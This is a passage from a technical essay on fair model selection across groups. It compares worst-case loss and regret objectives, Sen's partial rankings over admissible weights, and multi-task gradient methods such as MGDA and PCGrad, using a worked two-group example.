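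Another method calculates the two groups' regrets first and then takes their worst weighted sum. Over the full simplex this gives the same result, but over this range it gives 0.120 for A and 0.112 for B, so it picks B. It compares every model with losses of 0.10 for North and 0.40 for South, but no model achieves both. If one weighting will turn out to be the true one, Agarwal and Zhang's version seems better, since it compares each model only with what a single model could have done.

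*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, uses a similar standard. It studies a policy (a rule for how an AI system responds) that takes the weights as an input, and compares it with the best policy for each weighting. The paper shows that averaging over weightings and guarding against the worst weighting can favour different policies.

### Training and the cost of estimating each group's best loss

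Training to minimize worst-case regret takes an extra step because the developer doesn't know the lowest loss achievable for each group. Agarwal and Zhang first train a separate model for every group and record its loss. They then use the same game as group DRO, except that the adversary raises the weights of groups with high regret instead of high loss.

In the four-model example, the adversary moves weight towards South when the learner plays A, and towards North when it plays B. The weights settle near 45% for North and 55% for South, where A and B have the same weighted loss. The learner ends up with a random mix of about 9% A and 91% B, which gives each group an expected regret of 0.109, slightly better than playing B alone.

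Each round of this game requires solving a full training problem. Zhang and colleagues replace this with small steps on random samples, in three stages:

1. Train a separate model for each group.
2. Measure each model's loss on new examples from its group.
3. Train the shared model with group DRO, subtracting these losses.

Another version of the method trains the separate models and the shared model together, so the developer can stop training at any time. On census data, it reached a worst regret of 0.03 in 20 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for Agarwal and Zhang's method. Both methods still need one extra model per group.

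When there are too many groups for this, Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting the losses of a single reference model, such as the one with the lowest average loss. But if that model comes from the same family as the model in training, no other model in the family can have a lower loss for every group, so the reference is already a solution. In the four-model example, the developer would get A back. The shortcut can only help with a different kind of reference, such as a smaller network.

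An error in a group's estimated best loss changes how much training favors the group. If the estimate is too high, the group's regret looks too small and training neglects it. Suppose the developer's separate model for South reaches a loss of 0.50 instead of 0.40. A's worst regret then appears to be 0.10, and the developer picks A, as if C did not exist. Any estimate above 0.48 has this effect. Zhang and colleagues show that if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the errors add at most $2\delta$ to the worst regret. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that only differences between the errors matter, since an equal error for every group doesn't change the choice.

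The errors are unlikely to be equal. A separate model trained on a small group's few examples will often do badly on new people, so the estimate of that group's lowest achievable loss tends to be too high. The shared model also learns from everyone else, so it may do better for the group than the separate model does. The group's estimated regret is then negative, and the adversary has no reason to give it weight.

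Konti and colleagues deal with this by lowering each estimate by a margin that reflects its uncertainty. They hold out part of a group's data, choose and train a model on the rest, measure its loss on the held-out part, and repeat this for the other parts. They then resample these losses to see how much their average varies, and subtract half the width of the resulting confidence interval from the estimate. Small groups get a wider margin. If the margin is larger than the estimate, they subtract nothing from the group's loss, so the method treats a group with a very uncertain estimate as worst-group training would. They present the margin as a heuristic, not a guarantee.

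### How much data regret requires

For convex losses, Zhang and colleagues' three-stage method minimizes worst-case regret using only about three times as many examples as group DRO uses to minimize worst-case loss, with a similar rate of convergence. Regret can be easier to estimate than loss, because subtracting two losses on the same examples cancels much of the noise. For squared loss and a convex family of models, Agarwal and Zhang show that the sampling error in regret can shrink like $1/n$ when some model has almost no regret for any group, while the error in the worst-case loss can still shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

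The situation is worse for classification. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies $K$ groups that share the same best classifier but have different rates of wrong labels. Let $d$ measure how flexible the family of classifiers is. Up to constants and logarithms, about $d/\varepsilon + K/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to bring every group's error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-group error. Bringing every group within $\varepsilon$ of its own best error can take a further $K\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ examples, because the learner must also estimate that best error. For 1,000 groups, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first target takes about 200,000 examples and the second takes about a million more.

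Zhang and colleagues also consider groups of unequal size. Their basic method can use only as many examples from each group as the smallest group has. To use all the data, they multiply each group's regret by a factor that grows with the group's size. If the smallest group has 100 examples, the factor for a group with 10,000 is 5.5. This tightens the guarantee for large groups and does no harm if one model is best for everyone. But when the groups need different models, the larger group's regret in this example counts 5.5 times as much in the objective. This brings back some of the weighting by data share that robust training was meant to avoid.

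### Experiments with noisy groups

Zhang and colleagues created six groups with similar best classifiers and flipped 5% to 30% of the labels in each. Group DRO had lower losses on the two noisiest groups, and training for regret did on the other four. On census data, group DRO did slightly better on the three groups with the highest losses. One would expect these results from the two objectives, and they don't favour either overall.

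Hastings and colleagues used the celebrity photographs from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. In the original data each group has a single hair colour, so a model could in principle be right about everyone in it, which makes the group's regret equal to its error. To make the groups differ, Hastings and colleagues replaced half the labels of dark-haired men and women with coin flips. The table shows the largest regret of any group, in percentage points of accuracy, and the running time on the original data.

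| Training | Original labels | Noisy labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 28.9 | 4.8 |
| Minimax regret | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Hastings and colleagues' method | 13.3 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

With noisy labels, group DRO concentrated on the dark-haired groups, whose losses could not fall much, and did worse on blond men as a result. Training to minimize worst-case regret avoided this.

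Hastings and colleagues' own method avoids training a separate model for each group. It uses a second network, the adversary, which looks for a function $f$ that predicts the model's remaining errors in a group:

$$\max_f \mathbb{E}\big[2(Y-h(X))f(X) - f(X)^2\big]$$

If the errors are pure noise, nothing in the input predicts them, so the best $f$ is zero. If the model is systematically wrong, the best $f$ is $h_0 - h$, and the maximum is $\mathbb{E}[(h_0(X)-h(X))^2]$, the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The maximum excludes the noise, without requiring an estimate of it. For squared loss, with a flexible enough adversary, the method is equivalent to minimising the worst regret. One adversary network can serve all the groups, which explains the shorter running time.

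In both of these tests, the researchers added the noise themselves. Mo and colleagues also tested the methods on real data from 41,799 kidney transplants at 100 American centres, predicting how long a patient would go before the transplant failed or the patient died. On the original data, four methods had similar worst regrets, with ordinary pooled training slightly ahead. When they added noise to one centre's outcomes, however, group DRO's worst regret rose much faster than the others'. Group DRO can do badly when groups differ greatly in noise, but the differences between these centres were too small to matter.

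Konti and colleagues report larger gains on medical data, where their method cut worst-group loss by up to 79% and worst regret by up to 95% compared with existing methods. Their method also has a new architecture that lets groups with different medical tests learn from each other, so these figures don't measure the effect of using regret alone.

### What a developer owes a group that is hard to serve

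In the four-model example, choosing between the two objectives means choosing between B and C. B leaves South with a loss of 0.50 and North with 0.22, so someone who cares about how people end up will prefer C. But South gives up only 0.10 for North under B, while North gives up 0.28 for South under C, so someone who cares about what each group gives up for the other will prefer B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the choice between the average and the worst regret as a normative question about what it means to align an AI system with "the people". The choice between loss and regret is normative in the same way.

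Whether to subtract the unavoidable part of the loss depends on what that part represents. A language model has a higher loss on messages full of names and phone numbers because nobody could guess them. The people who write such messages are not worse served, so subtracting this part of the loss corrects the measurement. If the loss counts missed diagnoses, the unavoidable part is illness that doctors fail to treat. People who think the worst-off should have priority have no reason to ignore that illness just because no available model could prevent it.

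Minimizing worst-case regret, like minimizing worst-case loss, can impose a large loss on one group for a tiny gain to another, as in Agarwal and Zhang's counterexample. Minimizing a blend of the worst regret and the average would prevent this at moderate weights. Measuring regret also requires an honest account of each group's best possible outcome, and a group that reports its own losses could exaggerate how good that outcome is.

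The case for regret is weakest when a group is hard to serve because its data is scarce or poor. Konti and colleagues prove that if two groups contain the same kind of patient, and one has every test the other has plus some more, the group with more tests has the same or a lower minimum attainable loss. The group with fewer tests can therefore look harder to predict only because of which tests someone chose to order. Calculating regret subtracts each group's minimum attainable loss, which treats the effect of that choice as a fact about the patients.

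A developer could measure regret against what would be possible with better data. Suppose that with more examples from South, a model could reach a loss of 0.15 there. The worst regrets of the four existing models would then be 0.45, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.32, so the developer would pick C, as under worst-case loss. The developer has to guess the 0.15, but can inform the guess by training South's separate model on half of its data. If the loss is much higher than with all the data, collecting more would probably lower it further.

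Without such a correction, a developer can keep South's measured regret low by never collecting good data there, because poor data keeps South's lowest attainable loss high. The worst-group loss, however, would stay high until someone fixed the problem. Neither objective corrects for biased records, such as salaries that reflect discrimination. Hastings and colleagues acknowledge that such bias can remain after their method has dealt with the noise.

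## Ranking only where every weighting agrees

If each group's weight in the four-model example is between 0.4 and 0.6, minimising worst-case loss gives B and minimising worst-case regret gives A. The two rules use the same weights and losses, so their results differ because each rule adds its own attitude to uncertainty. The economist Amartya Sen avoided adding such an attitude by proposing that one option rank above another only if it ranks higher under every admissible weighting, with all other pairs left unranked.

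### Rough comparisons between people

In his 1970 paper on partial comparability, Sen observed that economists had considered only two extreme views on comparing people's welfare. Alfred Marshall had treated welfare as fully comparable, and Lionel Robbins had held that nobody could compare it at all. Sen developed a continuum of assumptions between the two.

Sen's best-known illustration is the burning of Rome. He argues in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that we can accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't place everyone's welfare on one exact scale. Economists who followed Robbins could not accept even this rough comparison. They had only the Pareto criterion, which cannot condemn the fire because Nero gained from it.

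Suppose the fire gives Nero one unit of welfare and costs each of a thousand other Romans a tenth of a unit. The losses outweigh the gain unless Nero's weight is at least 100 times that of each other Roman. Anyone who rules out weighting Nero that heavily can condemn the fire without choosing exact weights.

Sen links this to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no procedure based only on people's rankings of the options can meet a short list of mild conditions, which include always producing a complete ranking. Sen reports that putting numbers on each person's utility does not help if the numbers aren't comparable between people. But knowing only who is better off than whom is enough to avoid the impossibility.

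Sen (1970) treats this formally in the chapter *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. A quasi-ordering is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, summarises the model as a weighted sum of utilities whose weight vector is an unknown member of a convex cone, a set that contains every blend and every positive multiple of its members. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a ranking, so we can rescale each vector to sum to one, and the cone becomes an admissible set. Sen's weights multiply welfare instead of losses, which only reverses the direction of the comparison.

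### From the Pareto ranking to a complete one

Let $L_w(M) = \sum_a w_a F_a(M)$ be the weighted loss of model $M$. Over an admissible set $W$, $M$ ranks at least as high as $M'$ if

$$L_w(M) \le L_w(M') \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

A model $M$ ranks strictly above $M'$ if its loss is no higher under every admissible weighting $w$ and is lower under at least one. The two are unranked if each has a lower loss than the other under some admissible weighting.

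With the full simplex, this is the Pareto ranking. Each corner of the simplex puts all the weight on one group, so $M$ can rank at least as high as $M'$ only if no group has a higher loss under $M$. That condition is also sufficient, because no weighted sum of the losses can then be higher under $M$. With a single weight vector, each model has one score and the ranking is complete.

Between these extremes, the ranking depends on where each pair of models changes order. In the four-model example, every pair does so at exactly one value of South's weight:

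| Pair | South's weight where the order flips | Better below it | Better above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.222 | D | C |
| A and B | 0.545 | A | B |
| A and C | 0.583 | A | C |
| B and C | 0.615 | B | C |
| A and D | 0.667 | A | D |
| B and D | 0.824 | B | D |

A pair stays unranked if its flip point lies strictly inside the admissible range. All six pairs are unranked when South's weight can be anything from 0 to 1. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, two pairs are ranked, with B and C both above D. Four pairs are ranked with a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and all six with a range of 0.4 to 0.5, which gives the order A, B, C, D.

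Narrowing the set of weights never undoes a comparison, because whatever holds for every weight in a set also holds for every weight in any smaller set within it. Narrowing can at most turn a strict ranking into a tie. For example, A and D have the same weighted loss if South's weight is exactly two thirds. *Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference for the utility sum rule* (Fine, 1996) similarly shows that the sum of utilities becomes more decisive as one restricts the range of utilities people may have.

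A complete ranking therefore doesn't require exact weights. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, works out the minimum comparison between people needed to rank two given options. For A and B, the developer needs to know only whether South's weight is above or below about 0.545.

Sen thinks fairly limited comparability is often enough for social decisions. Pivato gives examples where it plausibly is, such as moving wealth from the extremely rich to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. In these cases the gains and losses are so unequal that the flip point lies far outside any range of weights that people seriously defend. The choice between A and B is harder because its flip point is close to equal weights, so people who differ only slightly about the weights can disagree about which model is better.

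### Checking the corners

A range of weights contains infinitely many weight vectors, but the developer does not have to test them all. The difference between two models' weighted losses is linear in the weights:

$$L_w(M) - L_w(M') = \sum_a w_a\,\big(F_a(M) - F_a(M')\big)$$

Suppose the admissible set has corners $v_1, \dots, v_m$. Every vector in the set is a blend $w = \sum_k \lambda_k v_k$, with non-negative $\lambda_k$ that sum to one. The difference at $w$ is the same blend of the differences at the corners, so if $M$ is at least as good as $M'$ at every corner, it is at least as good everywhere in the set.

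With two groups, the corners are the ends of the range. For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the developer needs eight numbers:

| Model | Weighted loss if South's weight is 0.4 | Weighted loss if South's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.332 | 0.388 |
| C | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| D | 0.404 | 0.426 |

B has a lower loss than C and D at both ends, so it ranks above both. A and C also rank above D. But A has a lower loss than B and C at one end and a higher loss at the other, so it is not ranked against either.

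The comparison has to use the same weights for both losses. If South's weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, B's weighted loss ranges from 0.332 to 0.444 and D's from 0.404 to 0.448. These intervals overlap, but B has a lower loss than D at every weight from 0.4 to 0.8.

The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of groups. If ten groups each have a weight between 0.05 and 0.15, there are 252 corners, each giving five groups the higher weight and five the lower. For twenty groups with weights between 0.025 and 0.075, there are 184,756. To test whether $M$ ranks at least as high as $M'$ without listing the corners, the developer sorts the groups by how much worse $M$ is than $M'$ for them and gives the highest admissible weights to the groups at the top. If the weighted loss of $M$ is still no higher than that of $M'$, it is no higher under any other admissible weighting.

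The same argument applies if the admissible set starts as a list of opinions. Suppose three members of a panel would give South a weight of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A model that is better than another at both 0.4 and 0.6 is also better at 0.5, so the ranking depends only on the lowest and highest weights. If a fourth member proposes 0.62, B no longer ranks above C. A new member can remove comparisons in this way but can never add one.

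### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, nothing ranks above A or B. C, which worst-group training would choose, ranks below B. A developer can use this ranking to discard C and D, but not to decide whether to release A or B.

Economists call an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative ranks above it. *Reason and Justice* describes a widely used view that complete reasoning requires finding an optimal option. In a complete ranking of a few options, the maximal options are also optimal. Here A and B are maximal, but neither is optimal. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) stresses that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. Releasing either A or B would be defensible in this sense.

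Two models can be unranked without being equally good. Suppose B ranks above C, but A is unranked against both. If A were as good as B, it would also rank above C. A developer who switches freely between unranked models can end up with a worse one. For example, the developer might replace B with A, then later replace A with C after comparing only those two. Neither replacement goes against the ranking of the two models involved, but C is worse than B under every admissible weighting. Comparing each candidate with all earlier models, as well as the current one, prevents this.

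A model can be maximal without being the best at any weight. With the full simplex, D is maximal because no single model is better than D at every weight, although at each weight some other model is better. An even random mix of B and C has expected losses of 0.30 for North and 0.45 for South, both lower than D's. If such mixes count as available models, D is no longer maximal.

### How this differs from a Pareto set

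Machine learning researchers also use incomplete rankings. Many methods for training on several objectives produce a set of Pareto-optimal models, called a Pareto set, from which a user or engineer picks one. Sen's approach leaves exactly this set when the full simplex of weights is allowed. The approaches differ when someone knows something about the weights, because the Pareto methods usually don't use that knowledge.

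This matters more as the number of groups grows. Suppose there are 100 models and ten groups, and each group's ranking of the models is random and independent of the others. The chance that a given rival is better than a model for all ten groups is then $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Even with 99 rivals, each model has less than a 10% chance of being excluded from the Pareto set, so more than 90 of the 100 should remain on average. In practice, a model that is better for one group is often better for several, so the set will usually be smaller. But with many groups, the Pareto criterion alone may rule out very little. Any limits on the weights can rule out more models, and a single weight vector would leave only one, barring ties.

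If each group has some weight in at least one admissible vector, every maximal model is Pareto-optimal, so the developer never gives up efficiency by using the narrower set.

Picking from a Pareto set also involves weights, even if nobody has stated them. An engineer who chooses B from the four models acts as if South's weight were between 0.545 and 0.615, and one who chooses A acts as if it were below 0.545. In Sen's approach, people have to state the admissible weights before they see which models remain, so others can dispute those weights. This seems worth the extra work when the choice affects people who had no part in it.

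A planner's information and aims are often too imprecise to settle on one measure of social welfare. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) note that economists in such cases often use a "unanimity" partial ordering, which ranks one option above another only when every measure under consideration agrees.

### Why a robust choice respects the ranking

A developer who must release a model can still apply a robust objective over the same admissible set. Doing so never contradicts a comparison on which all the weightings agree. To prove this, let $V(M)$ be the worst weighted loss of $M$ over $W$, and suppose that $M$ has a lower loss than $M'$ at every $w$ in $W$. Let $w^*$ now stand for a weighting at which $M$ does worst. Then

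$$V(M) = L_{w^*}(M) < L_{w^*}(M') \le V(M')$$

The strict inequality holds because $M$ is better at every weighting, including $w^*$. The last step holds because the worst loss of $M'$ is at least its loss at $w^*$. So $M'$ has a higher worst-case loss than $M$ and cannot minimize the robust objective. The proof assumes only that $W$ includes its boundary, as a range with its endpoints does, so that a worst weighting exists.

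If $M$ is better than $M'$ at some weightings and equal at others, the same steps give only $V(M) \le V(M')$. The two can then tie, and a developer who breaks the tie carelessly could select $M'$. For example, model E, which has a loss of 0.40 for both groups, ties with C under the full simplex.

The developer can avoid the problem by breaking ties for the lowest worst-case loss in favor of the model with the lowest average weighted loss over the corners. If $M$ ranks strictly above $M'$, it is no worse at any corner and better at one or more, so its average is lower. $M$ also ties for the lowest worst-case loss whenever $M'$ does. The rule therefore always picks a maximal model. For C and E, the corner averages are 0.39 and 0.40, so the developer chooses C.

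Minimising worst-case regret is also consistent with the ranking. Under any given weighting, a model's regret is its weighted loss minus a number that is the same for every model, so a model with lower loss under every weighting also has lower regret under every weighting. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

The guarantee covers only the set of weightings used in training. Worst-group training uses the full simplex and picks C, even if the developer has already ruled out giving South more than 0.6 of the weight. B's weighted loss is lower than C's across the remaining range, by 0.056 at one end and 0.004 at the other, so C is worse under every weighting still being considered. This is a strong reason to settle the admissible set before training, or to use an objective that matches it, such as the blend of average and maximum that shrinks the simplex to this range.

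### What the robust rule adds

Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, B has the lowest worst-case loss, at 0.388. C follows at 0.392, then A at 0.400 and D at 0.426. This complete ranking keeps every comparison in the incomplete one and adds two, placing both B and C above A.

Three complete rankings are consistent with the incomplete one, since B, C and D must appear in that order and A can go anywhere above D. Each of them is correct for some admissible weights:

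| South's weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.545 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.545 to 0.583 | B, A, C, D |
| 0.583 to 0.6 | B, C, A, D |

Minimising worst-case loss gives the ranking in the last row, which is correct for the smallest part of the range. Minimising worst-case regret gives the ranking in the first row. Both rankings keep every ordering that all the weightings agree on, and they differ only in where they place A.

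Preferring B to A therefore requires a reason beyond the admissible weights. The worst-case rule evaluates all four models as if South's weight were 0.6, where B is slightly better than A, and ignores B's larger disadvantage at 0.4. If the uncertainty is about who will use the system, a developer might defend this as insurance against the less favourable mix of users. If the uncertainty is a moral dispute, the rule sides with whoever gives South the most weight, and someone who would give South 0.4 can reasonably ask why that view should prevail.

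The two approaches also respond differently to a more extreme opinion. If the upper limit on South's weight rises from 0.60 to 0.62, the robust choice moves from B to C. Under Sen's approach, A and B remain maximal and C joins them. The incomplete ranking is now less useful because it no longer rules out C, but none of its comparisons between options has been reversed.

### Disagreement about inequality

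People who agree on the weights may still disagree about how much priority the worst-off should have. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, extend Sen's idea to this dispute, with climate policy and pandemics as examples. Their ranking must favour changes that help someone and harm nobody, and transfers from better-off to worse-off people. It must not depend on people whom the choice does not affect. These conditions, with a continuity condition, lead to a set of evaluation functions, each of which sums a concave function of each person's utility. One option ranks above another only if all the functions in the set agree.

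The q-fair objective fits this form because it sums a power of each group's loss. Suppose the groups have equal weights and people defend values of $q$ from 0, which gives the plain average, to 1, which squares the losses. Then B ranks above C, and C above D, for every $q$ in that range. A has the lowest loss at $q = 0$ and the highest at $q = 1$, so it cannot be ranked against any of the others.

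A robust rule would lose much of this information, because hedging over a range of power means is the same as using only the highest power. With an incomplete ranking, people who favour the plain average can still keep considering A. However, checking only the ends of the range is not enough in general, because these scores are not linear in $q$.

### Job training with limited data

An incomplete ranking can be enough to settle a practical question, as Han (2019) found for education and job training in *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering*. A policymaker first decides whether to give disadvantaged people a high school diploma, then whether to offer training to those with low earnings and whether to offer it to those with high earnings. These three yes-or-no choices give eight possible regimes, and the policymaker wants the one with the best average result, such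 as the highest employment rate.

The data do not show this directly. People partly choose their own schooling, so those with a diploma may differ from those without one in ways nobody recorded. The same records therefore fit many accounts of how people would have fared under each regime. Han considers all of them, as Sen considers all admissible weights. For each pair of regimes, Han uses linear programming to find the largest and smallest differences in welfare that are consistent with the data. If both have the same sign, one regime ranks above the other; otherwise the pair stays unranked.

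In an example with simulated data, two of the eight regimes were maximal. Both offered training to everyone, and they differed only in whether people also received a diploma. Han also gives policymakers a benchmark by listing complete rankings that are consistent with the incomplete one, like the three rankings of the four models.

To apply the method to real people, Han combined data from the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme, with census and education statistics. The ranking of expected earnings was again incomplete, but Han could still conclude that the best policy offers training only to people with low earnings. More expensive regimes did not necessarily do better. A policymaker could act on these results without knowing how the remaining regimes compare.

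Han judges all eight regimes by the same measure of welfare, and the ranking is incomplete because the data are limited. Better data or further assumptions, such as how people learn from their earlier results, can add comparisons. In *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's work, Gray calls this kind of incompleteness tentative, meaning that the decision maker has not yet settled how two options compare. Incompleteness is assertive when the decision maker denies that the options are comparable. The missing comparison between A and B is tentative if it comes from uncertainty about how many users live in South, but it may be permanent if it comes from a moral dispute.

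## Fixed weighted sums and gradient methods that seek Pareto-optimal models

Rankings and robust rules both require a list of models to choose from, and every neural network on the list requires a training run. Researchers in multi-task learning have long argued about how best to use those runs. They train one network to do several tasks, each with its own loss. For example, a self-driving car's network might label the objects in a street scene and also estimate how far away they are. If the tasks are groups of people, this is the problem of serving North and South with one model.

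The tasks share most of the network's parameters. The gradient of a loss points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small step against one gradient then raises the other loss.

The usual approach, linear scalarization, fixes one weight vector and minimises the weighted sum of the losses. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes a plain weighted sum of gradients as common practice for aligning language models with several objectives. The alternative methods recombine the gradients at every step and look for a Pareto-optimal model without a weight vector chosen in advance.

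### What a weighted sum can reach

Each model can be plotted as a point, with North's loss on the horizontal axis and South's on the vertical. All points with the same weighted loss lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the weighted loss means sliding this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching a model.

In the four-model example, the last model the line touches is A, B or C, depending on the slope, but never D, although D is Pareto-optimal. D has a loss of 0.36 for North and 0.47 for South. At the same North loss, the straight line from B to C has a South loss of about 0.41. D therefore lies in a dent in the frontier, and any line through it has B or C on the lower-loss side.

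If the losses are convex, the frontier has no such dents. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives a theorem that every Pareto-optimal model then minimises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

Chebyshev scalarization can select a model in the dent. The developer multiplies each group's loss by a factor and minimises the largest of the results. With a factor of 1.3 for North and 1 for South, the largest weighted loss is 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.494 for C and 0.47 for D, so the developer picks D. As North's factor rises from 1, the choice changes from C to D at about 1.24, to B at about 1.39 and to A at about 2.73.

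The same method works for any Pareto-optimal model whose losses are all positive. Dividing each group's loss by the loss this model gives that group makes the model's own weighted maximum 1. Another model can have a weighted maximum of 1 or less only if it is at least as good for every group, which Pareto optimality rules out unless its losses are identical. For D, the ratio of the two factors is 0.47/0.36, or about 1.31.

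### A step that helps both groups

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2012, looks for a step that lowers every loss at once. Let $g_N$ and $g_S$ be the gradients of the two groups' losses. Moving the parameters by $-\eta d$, for a small $\eta$, lowers the losses by about $\eta\, g_N \cdot d$ and $\eta\, g_S \cdot d$. MGDA chooses the direction $d$ that makes the smaller improvement as large as possible, with a penalty on the length of $d$:

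$$\max_d \; \min(g_N \cdot d,\; g_S \cdot d) - \tfrac12 \|d\|^2$$

The smaller of two numbers is also their lowest weighted average. We can therefore replace the minimum with $\min_\lambda v_\lambda \cdot d$, where $v_\lambda = \lambda g_N + (1-\lambda) g_S$ and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. As in worst-group training with convex losses, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference here. For a given $\lambda$, the best direction is $v_\lambda$ itself, which gives a value of $\frac12\|v_\lambda\|^2$. It remains to choose the $\lambda$ that makes this smallest, so the answer is the shortest vector $v_\lambda$ between the two gradients:

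$$\lambda^* = \frac{(g_S - g_N)\cdot g_S}{\|g_S - g_N\|^2}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives the same argument for any number of objectives. MGDA therefore guards against every possible weighting of the objectives, as worst-group training does, but it maximizes the smallest improvement at each step rather than minimizing the largest loss at the end.

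Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of North's and South's losses are $g_N = (4, 1)$ and $g_S = (-1, 1)$. With equal weights, the combined gradient is $(1.5, 1)$, and stepping against it lowers North's loss at a rate of 7 but raises South's at a rate of 0.5. The formula gives $\lambda^* = 0.2$ and a combined gradient of $(0, 1)$, and stepping against that lowers both losses at a rate of 1.

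The algorithm stops when the shortest vector is zero. The two gradients then point in opposite directions, or one of them is zero, and no direction lowers both losses to first order. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary but that the reverse may not hold. A model that is better for both groups could exist elsewhere in parameter space, and the gradients at the stopping point would not reveal it.

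### Projection, conflict-averse descent and bargaining

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced gradient projection, or PCGrad. When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other. It then adds up all the tasks' gradients. With three or more tasks, the result depends on the order of the projections, so PCGrad picks the order at random. The known guarantee of convergence to a Pareto-stationary point covers only two tasks with convex losses.

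*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and searches within a distance of $c\|g_0\|$ for the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across tasks. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary training with equal weights, and a large $c$ gives MGDA. When $c$ is below 1, the method still heads for a minimum of the average loss, so it mainly changes the path training takes.

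*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each task as a player negotiating over the next step. A player's gain is the rate at which its loss falls, and if the players don't agree, no step is taken. The method uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains. The resulting direction is $\sum_a \alpha_a g_a$, where each $\alpha_a$ is one divided by task $a$'s gain. Multiplying one task's loss by a constant multiplies the product of gains for every direction by that constant, so the chosen direction doesn't change.

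The table applies these methods to the two gradients above, with all steps scaled to the same length.

| Method | Rate of fall, North | Rate of fall, South | Implied weight on South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.88 | −0.28 | 0.50 |
| Gradient projection | 2.92 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Conflict-averse, $c = 0.5$ | 2.75 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.03 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

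The last column is possible because each of these steps is a weighted sum of the two gradients. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library with 21 such algorithms, uses the same formula for fixed weighting and gradient manipulation. The methods differ in who or what sets the weights and in whether they change during training.

### The dispute over tuning

Sener and Koltun adapted MGDA to deep networks. The method normally needs a separate gradient calculation for each task, so they used gradients at the layer where the tasks' outputs branch off, which can be computed in a single pass. This cut training on 40 tasks from 430 hours to 16.

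On images of two overlapping handwritten digits, equal weights gave accuracies of 96.5% for the left digit and 95.0% for the right. MGDA reached 97.3% and 95.9%, as good as a separate network for each digit, and none of the fixed weightings tested came close. On the celebrity photographs, where the 40 tasks are attributes such as hair colour, the average error was 9.62% with equal weights, 8.77% with a separate network for each attribute, and 8.25% with MGDA. The only other weightings tested on the photographs were two automatic schemes, because searching over fixed weights for 40 tasks was not feasible.

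Two groups of researchers then reran such comparisons with more careful baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested minimising the plain sum of the losses with standard regularisation, such as a penalty on parameter size. No specialised method it tested did consistently better, on images or in simulated robot control. The plain sum was also much faster. PCGrad took about 35 times as long on the celebrity photographs, and with 50 robot tasks the plain sum took 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

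The average errors on the celebrity photographs show how far the studies disagree:

| Study | Weighted sum, % error | MGDA, % error |
|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 |
| Xin and colleagues | 9.23 | 9.53 |

Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tuned their baselines too little. On this dataset, changing the learning rate and the penalty on parameter size affected the results far more than changing the method did. Some earlier figures also appear to be scores on the data used to choose the settings, and such scores tend to overstate performance.

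Kurin and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came from reducing overfitting, not from resolving conflict between tasks. Without regularization, the plain sum quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum. MGDA can stop at any point where the gradients cancel under some weighting, often before the sum reaches its minimum, so it works like early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that reweighting in group DRO did little until regularization stopped the network from fitting every example.

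Xin and colleagues' translation experiments are the most direct test, because they trace the whole frontier. They trained 54 models to translate English into French and Chinese, using six learning rates for each French weight from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. They kept the network small so that the two languages would compete for capacity. The specialised methods all produced models on the frontier traced by the fixed weights, and in most runs their weights barely changed during training.

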